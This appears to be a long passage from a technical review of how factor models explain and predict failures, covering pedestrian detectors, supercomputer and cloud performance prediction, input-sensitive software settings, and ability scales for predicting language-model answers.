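Kendall's tau measures whether two quantities tend to rise together. To apply it to distance, an analyst pairs every found pedestrian with every missed one, counts the pairs in which the found one was farther away, subtracts the pairs in which the found one was nearer, and scales the result to between −1 and 1. The measure needs no assumption about the shape of the data, but it can miss a relation that changes direction. Suppose half of all pedestrians stand sideways to the camera (90°), a quarter face it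 (0°) and a quarter have their backs to it (180°). If a detector finds 70% of those standing sideways and 90% of the others, tau is zero even though detection depends on the angle.

Mutual information does register such a relation. It is the amount by which knowing the factor x reduces uncertainty about the outcome y:

I(x; y) = Σ p(x, y) · log [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))], summed over all values of x and y

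In the example, the uncertainty about whether the detector finds a pedestrian is 0.72 bits, and knowing the angle reduces it by 0.05 bits. But mutual information has no sign, so it doesn't show whether sideways pedestrians are easier or harder to find.

Because both measures score each factor separately, they give a high score to a factor that is merely correlated with an important one, and can give a low score to a factor that matters only in combination with another.

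A random forest can use combinations of features. Its many decision trees each predict an outcome through a series of yes-or-no questions about the features, such as "Is the distance over 30 metres?" Each tree is trained on a random sample of the cases, with a random selection of features available at each question, and the forest averages the trees' answers. A forest is too complicated to interpret directly, so analysts use Shapley values to divide the difference between a prediction and the forest's average output among the features. In one case from Ponn and colleagues, the average output was 0.629 and the output for a particular pedestrian was 0.600. The pedestrian's closeness to the car raised the score, the small size of the box lowered it, and all the contributions summed to −0.029. Averaging the absolute contributions over many objects gives an overall ranking of the features.

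Such a ranking describes the forest, and it describes the detector only as far as the forest approximates it. For the reasons given earlier, it can also attribute the effect of an omitted feature to a recorded one. The calculation must also fill in values for features it treats as unknown. If it draws them from all the data, it may create a pedestrian who is 45 metres away but looks as large as one at five metres. Kuznietsov and colleagues avoided this by drawing only values that plausibly go together, so their Shapley values are the "observational" kind described earlier.

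### Ponn and colleagues: three camera detectors

Ponn and colleagues used nuScenes, a public collection of 20-second driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. They chose it over nine other data sets largely for its metadata. They retrained three camera-based object detectors (SSD, Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet) on some of the scenes and tested them on 300 others, which contained about 126,000 labelled objects within 50 metres of the car. Each object had 22 features.

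Of the individual factors, the object's size in the image had the largest effect. The detectors found none of the smallest objects and almost 90% of larger ones, and needed a box of at least 200 to 400 pixels to find anything. They found objects seen from the front or behind about 20 percentage points more often than objects seen from the side. They were roughly 10% more likely to find adults than children.

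Before fitting the forests, Ponn and colleagues tried to predict each of the 22 features from the others. They dropped those that were largely redundant, unless doing so made the forest less accurate. This left 15 features. For instance, they dropped the column for night because the time of day already implied it, so any effect of darkness appears under "time".

The forests correctly predicted the outcome for 84.8% of objects with SSD, 81.4% with Faster R-CNN and 82.6% with RetinaNet. The predictions for RetinaNet divide as follows.

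| | Forest predicted a miss | Forest predicted a detection |
|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet missed the object | 8,065 | 3,046 |
| RetinaNet found the object | 3,195 | 21,658 |

Ponn and colleagues consider this accuracy sufficient to transfer the forest's explanations to the detector, but it overstates how much the forest explains. RetinaNet found 69% of these objects, so always predicting "found" would be right 69% of the time. The metadata adds about 14 percentage points to that, and the forest still failed to predict 27% of the misses. The three forests have similar accuracies but explain quite different amounts. SSD found only 47% of objects, so always predicting "missed" would be right about 53% of the time, and the metadata adds about 32 points.

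The data split may also have improved the forests' results. Each forest was trained on 70% of the images and tested on the rest. Because the images come from short scenes, the same parked car can appear in both parts, a second or two apart, unless the split kept each scene's images together. A forest could then do well partly by recognising particular objects.

In the Shapley ranking for RetinaNet, occlusion and object type came first and rain came last. Yet Ponn and colleagues cite earlier studies in which bad weather lowered detectors' scores by 3% to 27%. They attribute the equally low influence of glare to a lack of images with really strong glare, and call their list of features "certainly not complete", since they largely took what the data set offered. As an extreme case of a missing feature, they mention that an attacker can alter a few pixels so that the detector no longer recognises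 an object. The metadata stays the same, so the forest's prediction doesn't change.

### Bayzidi and colleagues: hard conditions and rare ones

A detector may perform poorly in some condition because the condition makes detection hard, or because its training data contained few examples of it. More training data could fix the second problem but perhaps not the first. Bayzidi, Smajic and colleagues (2022), in *Performance Limiting Factors of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, tried to separate the two. They accepted a factor as "performance limiting" only if performance varied with it and the variation did not simply follow how common each value of the factor was in the data.

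They examined 21 factors in six networks. Seventeen of the factors came from earlier literature, and one of the four new ones is boundary edge strength, which measures how clearly a pedestrian's outline stands out. It is low for someone in a black jacket in front of a dark building. The team trained all six networks on more than 200,000 computer-generated samples from the German research project KI Absicherung, and five of them also on CityPersons, a set of 3,500 real samples. They included only pedestrians within 50 metres, as Ponn and colleagues did.

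Nine factors met the definition: occlusion, distance, height in the image, crowdedness, fog, wetness and three measures of edges. Occlusion had the strongest effect. The trends looked similar in networks built for different tasks, such as drawing boxes and locating body joints. Fog qualified only because the simulator that produced the artificial images could set its intensity, which is difficult to measure on a real street.

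Bayzidi and colleagues selected factors partly by looking at graphs. They included boundary edge strength despite its low correlation coefficient because its curve showed a clear relation. They advise against dismissing the other 12 factors until somebody has retrained the networks on data in which all values of a factor are equally common. That test would also distinguish hard conditions from rare ones more reliably than comparing two curves, since a condition can easily be both.

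A master's thesis by one of the team, *Safety Analysis of Deep Learning based 2D Pedestrian Detectors* (Smajić, 2022), shows how much the results depend on such choices. It assessed 21 factors on the same two data sets, again with six network architectures, but trained the networks differently and used a performance measure designed around the pedestrians who matter for safety. Sixteen factors qualified, including all of the original nine. The joint paper had set aside two of the four factors that Smajić considers most severe: the amount of visual detail in the pedestrian's box (its entropy) and the shape of the box.

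### Kuznietsov and colleagues: cameras and lidar

Kuznietsov and colleagues compared how well three camera detectors and three that use lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, found pedestrians in the 150 validation scenes of nuScenes. The camera detectors FCOS3D, MonoDIS and SpatialDETR found between 52% and 57% of the pedestrians. Among the lidar detectors, PointPillars found 63%, Megvii 72% and TransFusion-L 85%. The team supplemented the features in nuScenes with records from the nearest weather station, including temperature, humidity, rainfall, visibility and wind.

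For the camera detectors, the methods largely agree that distance, apparent size and occlusion matter most. The performance of two lidar detectors, Megvii and TransFusion-L, depended strongly on occlusion and on whether the pedestrian was moving. Lidar detectors in general were more likely to miss people who were standing, sitting or lying down. The study suggests this may be because the number and strength of laser reflections vary with a person's pose, as earlier work found.

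The pedestrian's orientation and the dimensions of the box had low values of Kendall's tau but fairly high mutual information. A relation that changes direction would produce this pattern, as in the example of the sideways pedestrians. An analyst who had calculated only tau would have thought these factors unimportant.

### Weather that hardly varied

Weather and location seemed to have little influence on whether most of the detectors found a pedestrian. But the weather data lacked haze, fog and heavy rain, as well as the cold days mentioned earlier. Visibility never fell below 6.3 kilometres, whereas haze typically means less than 4 kilometres and fog less than half a kilometre. Rainfall never exceeded 3.4 millimetres per hour, and heavy rain starts at about 6.

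Ponn and colleagues had also found that rain hardly mattered. This is weak confirmation because they too used nuScenes, and two analyses of the same mild weather will tend to agree.

Such narrow ranges also distort importance scores. Suppose a detector misses 5% of pedestrians in clear air and 50% in fog, and a factor model has a single column for fog. If a share p of the test cases is foggy, the average absolute Shapley value of fog is

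2 × p × (1 − p) × (difference in miss rate)

This comes to 22.5 percentage points when half of the cases have fog, 0.09 points when one in 1,000 does, and zero when none do. A value of 0.09 points would put fog at the bottom of almost any ranking, although fog is just as dangerous as when it is common. A low rank can therefore mean that a factor is harmless or that the test barely included it.

Predictions outside the recorded range are also unreliable. A decision tree splits only between values in its training data, so a forest trained on visibilities above 6.3 kilometres will treat a visibility of 100 metres exactly like one of 6.3 kilometres. A linear regression would extrapolate to 100 metres, but nothing in the data supports the slope there.

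Recording the column still has one advantage over omitting it, because anyone can then look up its minimum and maximum, see that the test included no fog, and refuse to rely on the model in fog.

Another weakness of the weather columns is that their values stay constant throughout each 20-second scene. The data contain about 6,000 samples but at most 150 different weather states, so there is much less evidence about weather than it seems. A precise reading such as wind direction can also identify a scene. If an unrecorded construction site made one scene difficult, a forest can learn that pedestrians are hard to detect when the wind blows from 212 degrees. This may be why the study found that wind direction had some influence on lidar detectors, since it is hard to see how it would affect a laser scanner.

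### PointPillars and the Rashomon effect

For PointPillars, the methods gave very different results. When each feature was considered alone, the pedestrian's speed and whether they were moving were more strongly related to misses than for any other detector, but both had fairly low Shapley values in the random forest. There, the most influential feature was the length of the pedestrian's box from front to back. Distance and location were also important, and even wind direction and dew point had a moderate influence.

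Kuznietsov and colleagues offer two explanations. Some factors may have a different influence in combination with others, which only the forest can take into account. The forest may also be one of many that would predict the misses equally well while relying on different features, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect.

The effect arises easily when features are correlated. Suppose it rained every night of a test and never during the day. One forest might separate the cases by darkness and another by rain. Both would make the same predictions on the test data and so score the same on any measure of accuracy, but the first would rank darkness as the most important feature and the second would rank rain highest. They would make different predictions for a dry night.

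Something similar could have happened with PointPillars. A walking person's box is longer than a standing person's because of the stride, so a forest might use length as a proxy for the movement that the single-factor measures pick up. If so, the rankings reflect much the same weakness through different features. An engineer who read only the forest's ranking might look for a problem with body size.

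Fitting many forests of similar accuracy would test whether the ranking stays the same. Agreement between methods makes the results for the camera detectors more credible than those for PointPillars. But every method in the study used the same columns, so their agreement is no evidence that the list of columns was complete.

### Finer analysis and richer metadata

Later studies have tried to improve both the analysis and the metadata. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera detector and a lidar detector on the same 187,544 objects in nuScenes. Both detectors found 37.8% of the objects, only the camera detector found 8.6%, only the lidar detector found 22.4%, and neither found the remaining 31.2%. A model made of decision trees then predicted which of these four outcomes applied to each object. Its macro-F1 score, which balances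 false and missed predictions for each outcome and equals 1 for a perfect model, was 0.69. For objects that only the camera detector found, the score was just 0.45. The team put all objects from each scene together in either the training or the test data, which rules out the kind of leakage that may have helped the forests of 2020.

Across all objects, the Shapley ranking put the number of laser points on the object first, distance second and the type of object third. Cao and colleagues repeated the calculation for four ranges of distance and found that this order held in none of them. Within 10 metres, the most important feature was the number of laser points; from 10 to 30 metres, it was the type of object; from 30 to 50 metres, the object's volume; and beyond 50 metres, distance. An overall ranking can therefore be wrong for each of the groups it combines.

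Their model seems to have captured real differences in sensor reliability. The team used its results to map how reliable each sensor is in each position around the car, and added the map to four detectors that combine camera and lidar data. On a standard score out of 100, one detector gained 1.3 points and another gained 1.1, of which further training without the map accounted for only 0.3. The other two gained 0.4 and 0.1, and the 0.1 gain was not statistically significant. When the team tried a map of random values on one detector, it performed slightly worse.

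Cao and colleagues deliberately left weather and lighting out of this model. They argue that a label for a whole scene can't explain why a camera detector found one pedestrian in the rain and missed the next, and that explaining this would require an estimate of exposure or reflectance for each object, which no data set provides. A scene label can't distinguish between two pedestrians in the same image, but a rain label could still show that the detector misses more pedestrians overall in wet scenes, which an operator needs to know when deciding whether to drive in the rain.

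Vision-language models, which relate images to text, can provide metadata more cheaply than human labelling. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) starts from a list of properties that might appear in an operational design domain and uses a vision-language model called CLIP to label each image for those properties. It then searches for combinations of labels with unusually high error rates.

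CLIP makes mistakes, and these dilute the differences between groups. Suppose a detector misses 40% of people in hats and 10% of others, and that CLIP is right about 60% of the people it labels "hat" and 95% of those it labels "no hat". The miss rate for the label "hat" is then 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 10% = 28%, and for "no hat" it is 11.5%. Given the reliability of the labels, an analyst can reverse the calculation:

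true error = [e₁ × q₀ − e₀ × (1 − q₁)] / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)

Here e₁ and e₀ are the error rates for the labels "hat" and "no hat", and q₁ and q₀ are the shares of those labels that are correct. The formula gives (0.28 × 0.95 − 0.115 × 0.4) / 0.55, which is the correct 40%. Gannamaneni and colleagues estimate the labels' reliability by having people check 60 images per property.

The test used about 200,000 celebrity portraits with existing human labels and a network meant to recognise the person in each. The network often failed when the person wore a hat. For women in hats, the true error rate was 69%. CLIP's labels gave an estimate of 38%, which the correction raised to 61%. The correction can also overshoot. For people in hats without a beard, it gave 69% when the true rate was 51%. Without the correction, the search ranked pale-skinned people in hats as the worst group because CLIP labelled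 skin tone poorly, but the method's quality check discarded this result.

The correction assumes that the detector's errors do not depend on CLIP's. The experiments showed that this assumption does not always hold, and it is doubtful on the road, where darkness or occlusion can cause both models to make errors. CLIP also labels pedestrians in street scenes less accurately than faces in portraits. More fundamentally, as Gannamaneni and colleagues acknowledge, the method finds weaknesses only along the listed dimensions. It also cannot cover conditions missing from the images. For example, it can label fog only in images that contain fog.

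A closed list limits other uses of such models too. *CorrectAD* (2025) analyses collisions caused by faulty path planning. It shows video from six perspectives to a model and asks whether the foreground, the background or the weather was to blame. The prompt has no category for other causes, such as a faulty sensor.

Kuznietsov and colleagues name causal methods as a next step, and *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (2025) proposes one kind. A causal Bayesian network is a diagram whose arrows lead from causes to effects, with probabilities attached. If the arrows are right, the diagram shows which columns an analyst should adjust for when estimating the effect of darkness. This could sometimes decide between equally accurate models. But the analyst has to justify the arrows, often with knowledge from outside the data, and a cause nobody thought of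 will be missing from both the table and the diagram.

### Predicting errors from the image itself

*MetaErr* (Totakura and Chakraborty, 2026) does without metadata. It trains a second network to predict, from the image itself, whether an image classifier will label it correctly. The second network learns from the classifier's correct and incorrect predictions on held-out images. Glare or a wet road could influence its prediction even if no one had listed them, as long as they are visible in the image.

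In one test, the first network classified 64.1% of the images in CIFAR-10 correctly. Among the 70% of images that the second network rated most trustworthy, the first was right on 91.5%, compared with 90.9% when images were selected by the first network's own confidence. The gain was small, but the second network's selection was nearly perfect, because a network that is right on 64.1% of all images can't be right on more than about 91.5% of any 70% of them. However, the paper reports 92.5% for a combination of the two methods, which exceeds that limit, so at least one of its figures must be wrong.

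Totakura and Chakraborty aim to predict errors, not to explain them. A warning that the perception network is likely to fail on an image could make a car slow down, but an engineer could not learn from it which condition to add to the operational design domain. The second network was also trained and tested on images from the same collections, so it may fail in new conditions along with the first. The paper leaves object detection to future work.

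## Repeated runs and withheld features in computing systems

A computer job is easier to repeat than an encounter between a pedestrian and a car, which nobody can recreate exactly. An operator can run the same program on the same data with the same settings, and the machine records how fast it ran. The spread in speed among these runs directly measures the lowest prediction error a factor model can reach. Experimenters can also withhold a feature and measure how much worse the predictions become.

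### Jobs that look identical in the logs

Isakov, Currier and colleagues (2022), in *A Taxonomy of Error Sources in HPC I/O Machine Learning Models*, investigated why models of supercomputer performance do worse in use than in testing. They used logs of about 100,000 jobs on Theta and 1.1 million on Cori, two American supercomputers. The models predict a job's throughput, the rate at which it reads and writes data. Most of their information about a job comes from Darshan, a tool that logs totals such as the amount of data moved, the number of files opened and the sizes of the reads and writes.

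The team divides a model's prediction error into five parts:

error = application modelling + system modelling + unfamiliar jobs + contention + noise

Application-modelling error arises when a model makes poor use of what the logs record about the program. System-modelling error arises when the whole machine's condition changes, for instance because a storage component is failing, and the model has no information about the change. Unfamiliar jobs have few or no counterparts in the training data. Contention is the effect of other jobs sharing the network or disks at the same time. Noise is randomness, such as lost network packets, that no model could predict.

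To measure the first part, Isakov and colleagues searched the logs for duplicates, meaning jobs of the same program whose recorded features are all identical. As in the earlier calculation of the floor, the average throughput of each set of duplicates is the best possible prediction for its jobs. The team subtracted that average from each job's throughput, corrected for the small size of many sets, and took the median of the absolute differences. On Theta, 19,010 jobs (23.5%) were duplicates, and the median error was 10.01%. On Cori, 54% of jobs were duplicates, and the median error was 14.15%.

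If the duplicates are typical of all jobs, these figures are the lowest median errors any model can reach with the same features. The team trained 8,046 versions of a model made of decision trees, and the best reached 10.51% on Theta. An automated search through neural networks reached 14.3% on Cori. Two very different kinds of model came close to the estimated limit, so a better algorithm would have reduced the error only slightly.

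Such jobs are duplicates only in what the logs record. Darshan stores totals, so two jobs that read the same amount of data in a different order could look the same. To check whether a feature of the program was missing, the team added 48 columns from a second logging layer and, on Theta, the job scheduler's records. Neither reduced the error on new jobs. The scheduler's records did reduce it on the training data, but only because exact start and end times made every job unique, which let the model memorise individual jobs. This is evidence against a missing program feature among those that are logged, but the model could still lack one that no system records.

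### Start time as a proxy for the state of the machine

Next, the team gave a model one extra column, the start time of each job. Start time is a proxy for anything that affected the whole machine at that time. If storage was slow for a week in March, the model can learn from that week's training jobs to predict low throughput for test jobs from the same week, without any information about the cause.

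The median error fell from 16.49% to 10.02% on Cori and from 10.96% to 7.88% on Theta. A large part of the variation among seemingly identical jobs had therefore come from an omitted feature that changed over time. The model had to be much larger than before to memorise the machine's history.

The team could look for that feature on Cori, because the machine also kept logs of its storage servers, with 37 features such as processor load, memory use and how full the disks were. A model with these logs instead of the start time had a median error of 9.96%, almost the same as with the start time. The start time could stand in for the state of the machine, but also for an unrecorded property of the programs, because research groups may submit many similar jobs in the same week. The similar improvement from the storage logs is some evidence against this second explanation, since the logs don't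 directly describe the programs. Theta had no such logs, so its result is more ambiguous.

A job's start time helps with diagnosis but not with forecasting, because the training data contains no jobs from the period being forecast. In another test, Isakov and colleagues trained a model on jobs from January 2018 to July 2019. It did well on held-out jobs from those months, but its error rose sharply on later ones.

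### Unfamiliar jobs, contention and noise

The team identified unfamiliar jobs by training varied neural networks and comparing their predictions, which tend to differ more when the training data contain few similar jobs. By this measure, 0.7% of the jobs on Theta were unfamiliar, and they accounted for 2.4% of the error. On Cori, unfamiliar jobs accounted for 2.1% of the error. Most unfamiliar jobs ran rare or new applications. These shares are low partly because the test jobs came from the same period as the training jobs, and the networks' predictions differed more for jobs from 2020.

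To estimate the last two parts, contention and noise, the team compared duplicate jobs that started within a second of each other. These jobs ran with the machine in the same state, so the remaining differences come from these two sources. On Theta, 70% of these sets contained only two jobs, and the spread around the average of so few jobs tends to underestimate the true variance. The standard correction multiplies the variance by n/(n − 1), where n is the number of jobs in the set, which doubles it for a pair. After this correction, about two-thirds of jobs should have a throughput within 5.71% of the predicted value on Theta and within 7.21% on Cori.

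The table shows how the error of an initial, untuned model on Cori divides among the five parts, with contention and noise combined.

| Source of error | How the team measured it | Approximate share on Cori |
|---|---|---|
| Application modelling | Comparing the model with the averages of duplicate jobs | 33% |
| System modelling | Adding the start time | 9% |
| Unfamiliar jobs | Finding jobs on which neural networks disagree | 2% |
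| Contention and noise | Comparing duplicates that started together | 42% |
| Unexplained | | 14% |

On Theta, the unexplained share was 32.9%. Isakov and colleagues point out that duplicate jobs may differ from other jobs, which would bias the estimates. The 9% for system modelling is also hard to reconcile with the start-time test, which removed about 40% of a well-tuned model's error on Cori. If tuning had already removed a third of the initial error, that 40% would be about a quarter of the initial error. Each share's order of magnitude is probably more reliable than its exact figure.

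Isakov and colleagues conclude that noise is the dominant source of error. Their measurement doesn't quite support this, because it can't separate noise from contention, which is caused by other jobs on the machine. Detailed logs of network traffic might capture some of this contention as a feature, but the team considers such logging impractical because it would need vast amounts of storage and slow the jobs down. The 42% therefore includes the effect of omitted features along with any true randomness.

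Statisticians distinguish "aleatoric" uncertainty, which comes from chance, from "epistemic" uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, but studies differ on how to classify missing features. Isakov and colleagues count them as aleatoric, because collecting data on more jobs would not help. Akhauri and colleagues, in their study of Google's clusters, count them as epistemic, because recording more features would help. A report that most of a model's error is aleatoric may therefore mean that the error is unavoidable, or only that nobody has recorded the relevant features.

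### Repeated runs under controlled conditions

In *On the Use of ML for Blackbox System Performance Prediction*, Fu, Gupta and colleagues (2021) deliberately repeated jobs and then looked for what made performance vary. They ran 13 applications on Amazon's cloud, including web servers, databases and eight programs that use Spark, a system for processing data on many machines at once. They tried to predict performance with six kinds of model, from linear regression to neural networks.

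Their best-case test made prediction as easy as possible. It varied only one condition at a time: the input size, the number of workers sharing the job or the type of machine. All runs with a given input size used the same data, on servers that no other customer was using. The team ran each setting ten times, and the training data included runs with exactly the settings the model had to predict, so prediction required only the results of earlier runs of the same job.

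They measured error relative to the actual performance:

error = √(average of [(actual − predicted) / actual]²)

They also calculated the lowest error that any model could achieve, using an "oracle" that finds the best single prediction for each setting from the test results themselves. Suppose a job takes 10 seconds in half of its runs and 20 seconds in the other half. The best single prediction is 12 seconds, because an error of a given length counts for more on a short run. This is 2 seconds too long for the short runs and 8 seconds too short for the long ones, which gives a root-mean-square relative error of 32%. A model can't do better unless it has a feature that distinguishes the two kinds of run.

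The lowest possible error exceeded 15% in at least a fifth of the tests for five of the 13 applications, though the team had expected errors well below 5%. For memcached, which keeps data in memory for quick access, it exceeded 40% in about a fifth of the tests. No application stayed below 10% in every test. The trained models were nearly as accurate as the oracle, so poor tuning did not explain the high errors.

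### The causes of "irreducible" error

Fu and colleagues then traced the variation to its causes, and checked each one by removing it and repeating the runs. In the sorting program Terasort, for example, Spark started work as soon as 80% of the workers were ready, and divided the data among those workers. Small differences in start-up time changed how many workers were ready, and so how fast the job ran.

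Another program, LR1, periodically cleared unused data from memory. In some runs it mostly did quick partial clean-ups, while in others it got stuck doing slow full ones, depending on whether an internal estimate was just above or just below a threshold. One pair of runs diverged after about 24 seconds, when their free space differed by roughly 10 megabytes out of a gigabyte. Adding 50 megabytes of memory prevented the slow runs.

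| Application | Cause of the variation | Lowest possible error before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terasort (sorting) | Number of workers ready at the start | 12.6% | 2.6% |
| LR1 (classification) | Quick or slow memory clean-ups | 18.2% | 2.1% |
| PageRank (network analysis) | Order of independent steps | 18.2% | 3.2% |
| KMeans (clustering) | Detours in requests to Amazon's storage service | 15.2% | 1.0% |
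| TensorFlow Serving (running neural networks) | Random distribution of requests among busy servers | 11.8% | 6.7% |
| memcached (data store) | Distance between the rented machines | 36.9% | 2.4% |
| nginx (web server) | Varying limits on network speed | 15.6% | 2.0% |

In most of these programs, almost all of the variation came from particular conditions that somebody could record. Fu and colleagues call the original errors irreducible because a model could not learn these causes from settings known before a run, so the errors were irreducible only for a model that used the chosen features and made its prediction at that point. For memcached, they suggest measuring the signal delay between the machines and adding it as a feature. Some of the supposed noise on the supercomputers may have similar causes.

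Finding them can take a lot of work. The team estimated that the investigations took 80 person-days in total, including 39 for the memory clean-ups. The team also had to look inside the black box, at source code and detailed traces of each run.

Such inside knowledge doesn't always improve a factor model. *Hardness, Structural Knowledge, and Opportunity* (Gheibi, Kästner and Jamshidi, 2025) reports that knowing a system's internal structure significantly improved predictions for a hotel-booking application, but not for a simulated self-care app. In further simulations, this knowledge helped numerical predictions mainly when the system was complex.

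Most of the fixes also have drawbacks. For example, if Spark waits for every worker, one slow or broken worker can hold up the whole job. Fu and colleagues instead left the applications unchanged and had the models predict three possible values for each run, scoring only the value closest to the truth. In the best-case test, this reduced the error to below 10% in at least nine-tenths of tests for all but two applications. An operator could use the three values to plan for the worst case, but would still not know which one to expect in a given run.

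Removing the causes made the best-case test easy, with the lowest possible error below 10% in at least 90% of the tests for every application. The team then trained the models without any runs that used the settings to be predicted. With the causes still removed, the best model's error exceeded 10% in at least a tenth of the tests for ten of the 13 applications, and 60% in at least a tenth of the tests for memcached.

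The worst failure was in go-fasthttp, a program for building web services. When the team varied the load on it, the average error was 128.6%, but this fell to 4.9% when the tests at the highest load were excluded. At that load, requests start to queue and response times rise abruptly. Repeating runs at lower loads would not have shown this, however many there were. Load was a recorded feature, but the training data did not cover the range where its effect changed.

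### The input file as a missing feature

In the best-case test, only the size of the input changed, not its contents. When Fu and colleagues generated new data for every run, the clustering program KMeans became hard to predict again. The lowest possible error exceeded 20% in more than 60% of the tests. The number of rounds KMeans needs depends on the values in the data, but the only information the factor model had about the data was its size.

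Many programs have dozens of settings, and researchers build factor models to predict which combination will work best. In *Input Sensitivity on the Performance of Configurable Systems* (2021), Lesoil, Acher and colleagues tested eight widely used programs, each with between 16 and 201 combinations of settings and between 30 and 1,939 input files, and collected almost two million measurements.

For every pair of files, the researchers compared how the combinations of settings ranked. The rank correlation is 1 if the order is the same for both files and −1 if it is reversed. For poppler, which extracted images from PDF documents, the correlations for running time ranged from −0.94 to 1, so the best settings for one document could be among the worst for another. Three of the programs, including the compression tool xz, were much less sensitive to the input. With xz, the same settings produced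 the smallest compressed file for every input.

In the video encoder x264, an omitted feature can change the direction of an effect. The encoder's mbtree setting influences the bitrate, the amount of data used per second of video. Lesoil and colleagues divided 1,397 videos into four groups in which the settings had similar effects. The effects in the table are average regression coefficients, and a positive coefficient means that switching mbtree on makes the video larger.

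| Group of videos | Number of videos | Effect of mbtree on bitrate |
|---|---|---|
| Action, such as sports and news | 470 | +0.33 |
| High resolution | 219 | −0.68 |
| Nearly still, such as lectures | 292 | −0.42 |
| Ordinary | 416 | −0.11 |

The average over all the videos is about −0.12, and a linear factor model with only the settings as features would give roughly this figure. That estimate would be about right for ordinary videos, too weak for lectures and of the wrong sign for sports. A company that relied on it to save storage space would make its sports videos larger. As with the detector in the wetter city, a change in the mix of videos would change the average effect.

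To estimate how much performance is lost by ignoring the input, Lesoil and colleagues compared the best settings for each file with the best settings for another file chosen at random. On average, the file's own best settings performed 1.38 times as well, which they describe as a 38% loss. In the most extreme case, extracting the images from a PDF took ten times as long with the wrong settings. The comparison assumes that a model always finds the best settings for the file it was trained on, so none of the loss comes from errors in the model.

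The team measured each combination of settings and input file only once. Random variation may therefore explain some of the low correlations, especially for files where the settings make little difference. But it is unlikely to explain an effect that is positive in one large group of videos and negative in another.

For poppler, choosing the other file from the same group reduced the average loss from 49% to between 1% and 12%. The team formed the groups from measured performance, so this result depends on having already measured the files. For new files, the team proposes predicting the group from properties such as a video's resolution and amount of motion, which would serve as proxies for whatever makes the encoder respond differently.

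Lesoil and colleagues also reviewed 65 research papers that build models of this kind. About 94% of them studied at least one program that processes input files, and over a third of those did not vary the input. A model built with only one input file can be accurate for new combinations of settings and still fail on a different file. Testing it on the original file can't reveal this.

### Recording far more about the system

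One response to the large errors caused by omitted features is to record everything available. Akhauri and colleagues did something close to this for Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines in Google's computing clusters. They wanted to predict how much work a cluster would do per unit of computing resource. Clusters are hard to describe in a table because they contain different numbers of jobs and types of machine, and new types keep appearing.

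They therefore wrote the description out as text, giving the cluster's name and location, the time, the scheduler's settings, the mix of machines, and the performance of individual jobs on each type of machine. They trained a small language model from scratch on such descriptions and their outcomes, and it generated each prediction digit by digit from the text.

The language model's mean squared error was about a hundredth of the calculated floor for a table that contained only the scheduler's settings, so its typical error was about a tenth as large. The improvement must therefore have come from the additional information.

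The factor of 100 is also partly due to how few features the table contained. An analyst could have added columns for the cluster, the time and the number of machines of each type. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain those columns would have provided, so it is stronger evidence for recording more features than for recording them as text. In a separate test, adding the time to the description substantially improved the predictions, much as the start time did on the supercomputers. Time is again a proxy for other features, such as the number of YouTube jobs, which is smaller at night.

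Even the language model in the main comparison received only the beginning of most descriptions. The records of individual jobs average about 268,000 characters per description, and the model could process only 4,096 tokens (words or fragments of words). In other tests, including more than about 3,000 tokens helped little, which suggests that the remaining records added less than the features before them.

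The outcomes came from a simulator that reruns the scheduling from a saved snapshot of a real cluster. Conditions missing from the snapshot can affect the real cluster but not the simulated result, so the experiment may make performance look more predictable than it is in practice.

The test cases for familiar clusters were also a random sample from the same months as the training cases. For an unfamiliar cluster, the team usually trained the model further on a small number of results from that cluster. With 512 examples from one new cluster, the model did as well as on a familiar one. The model can learn the average effect of an unlogged condition from these examples, but only as long as that condition stays the same. An operator would also have to collect these examples before relying on the predictions.

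A richer description makes it harder to measure what is missing. Every description in the Borg data was unique, so the unavoidable error could not be estimated from duplicates. On some clusters the model's single-number predictions were much less accurate. Akhauri and colleagues attribute this to higher noise, but unlogged conditions could produce the same pattern. Repeated simulations from the same snapshot would show how much of the variation arises by chance within the simulator, though each takes one to 18 hours.

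## Predicting the success of language models from features of the task

A factor model for pedestrian detectors can include distance and lighting because every test case has both. A language model, which generates text in response to text, may receive a chemistry question, a contract and a riddle, and few factors apply to all three. Developers mostly test language models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and report an average score for each. A user can't judge from an average alone whether the model will answer a particular question correctly.

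In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) use 18 scales to rate how much each question demands of anyone who answers it. Eleven scales cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning, finding the relevant information, and working out what other people believe. Five cover knowledge of broad fields, from the natural sciences to everyday life. The last two are atypicality, which is low for questions that a model may have memorised because similar ones are common, and volume, which grows with the time a competent person would need. The researchers also record unguessability, the chance that a guess is wrong, which is 75% for a multiple-choice question with four options.

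Each scale runs from 0 to "5+", with a written description and three sample questions for every level. For example, a puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while she was away may rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. In traditional exam analysis, a question's difficulty is the share of people who answer it correctly, so it depends on who took the exam. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026), which reuses the written scales, points out that they avoid this dependence.

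GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Five people also rated a sample of the questions. Their agreement with one another averaged 0.83 on an index where 0.7 counts as good, and GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus averaged 0.86. Zhou and colleagues then gave the questions to 15 language models. For each model, they trained a random forest to predict from the 19 columns which questions the model would answer correctly.

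### What a benchmark score leaves out

The ratings also yield an estimate of each model's abilities. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it answers half of the questions correctly, counting only questions that demand no more on any other scale. In the simplest version of the calculation, the chance of meeting a single demand is

chance = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − demand))

A model with an ability of 4 then has an 88% chance of meeting a demand of 2 and a 27% chance of meeting a demand of 5.

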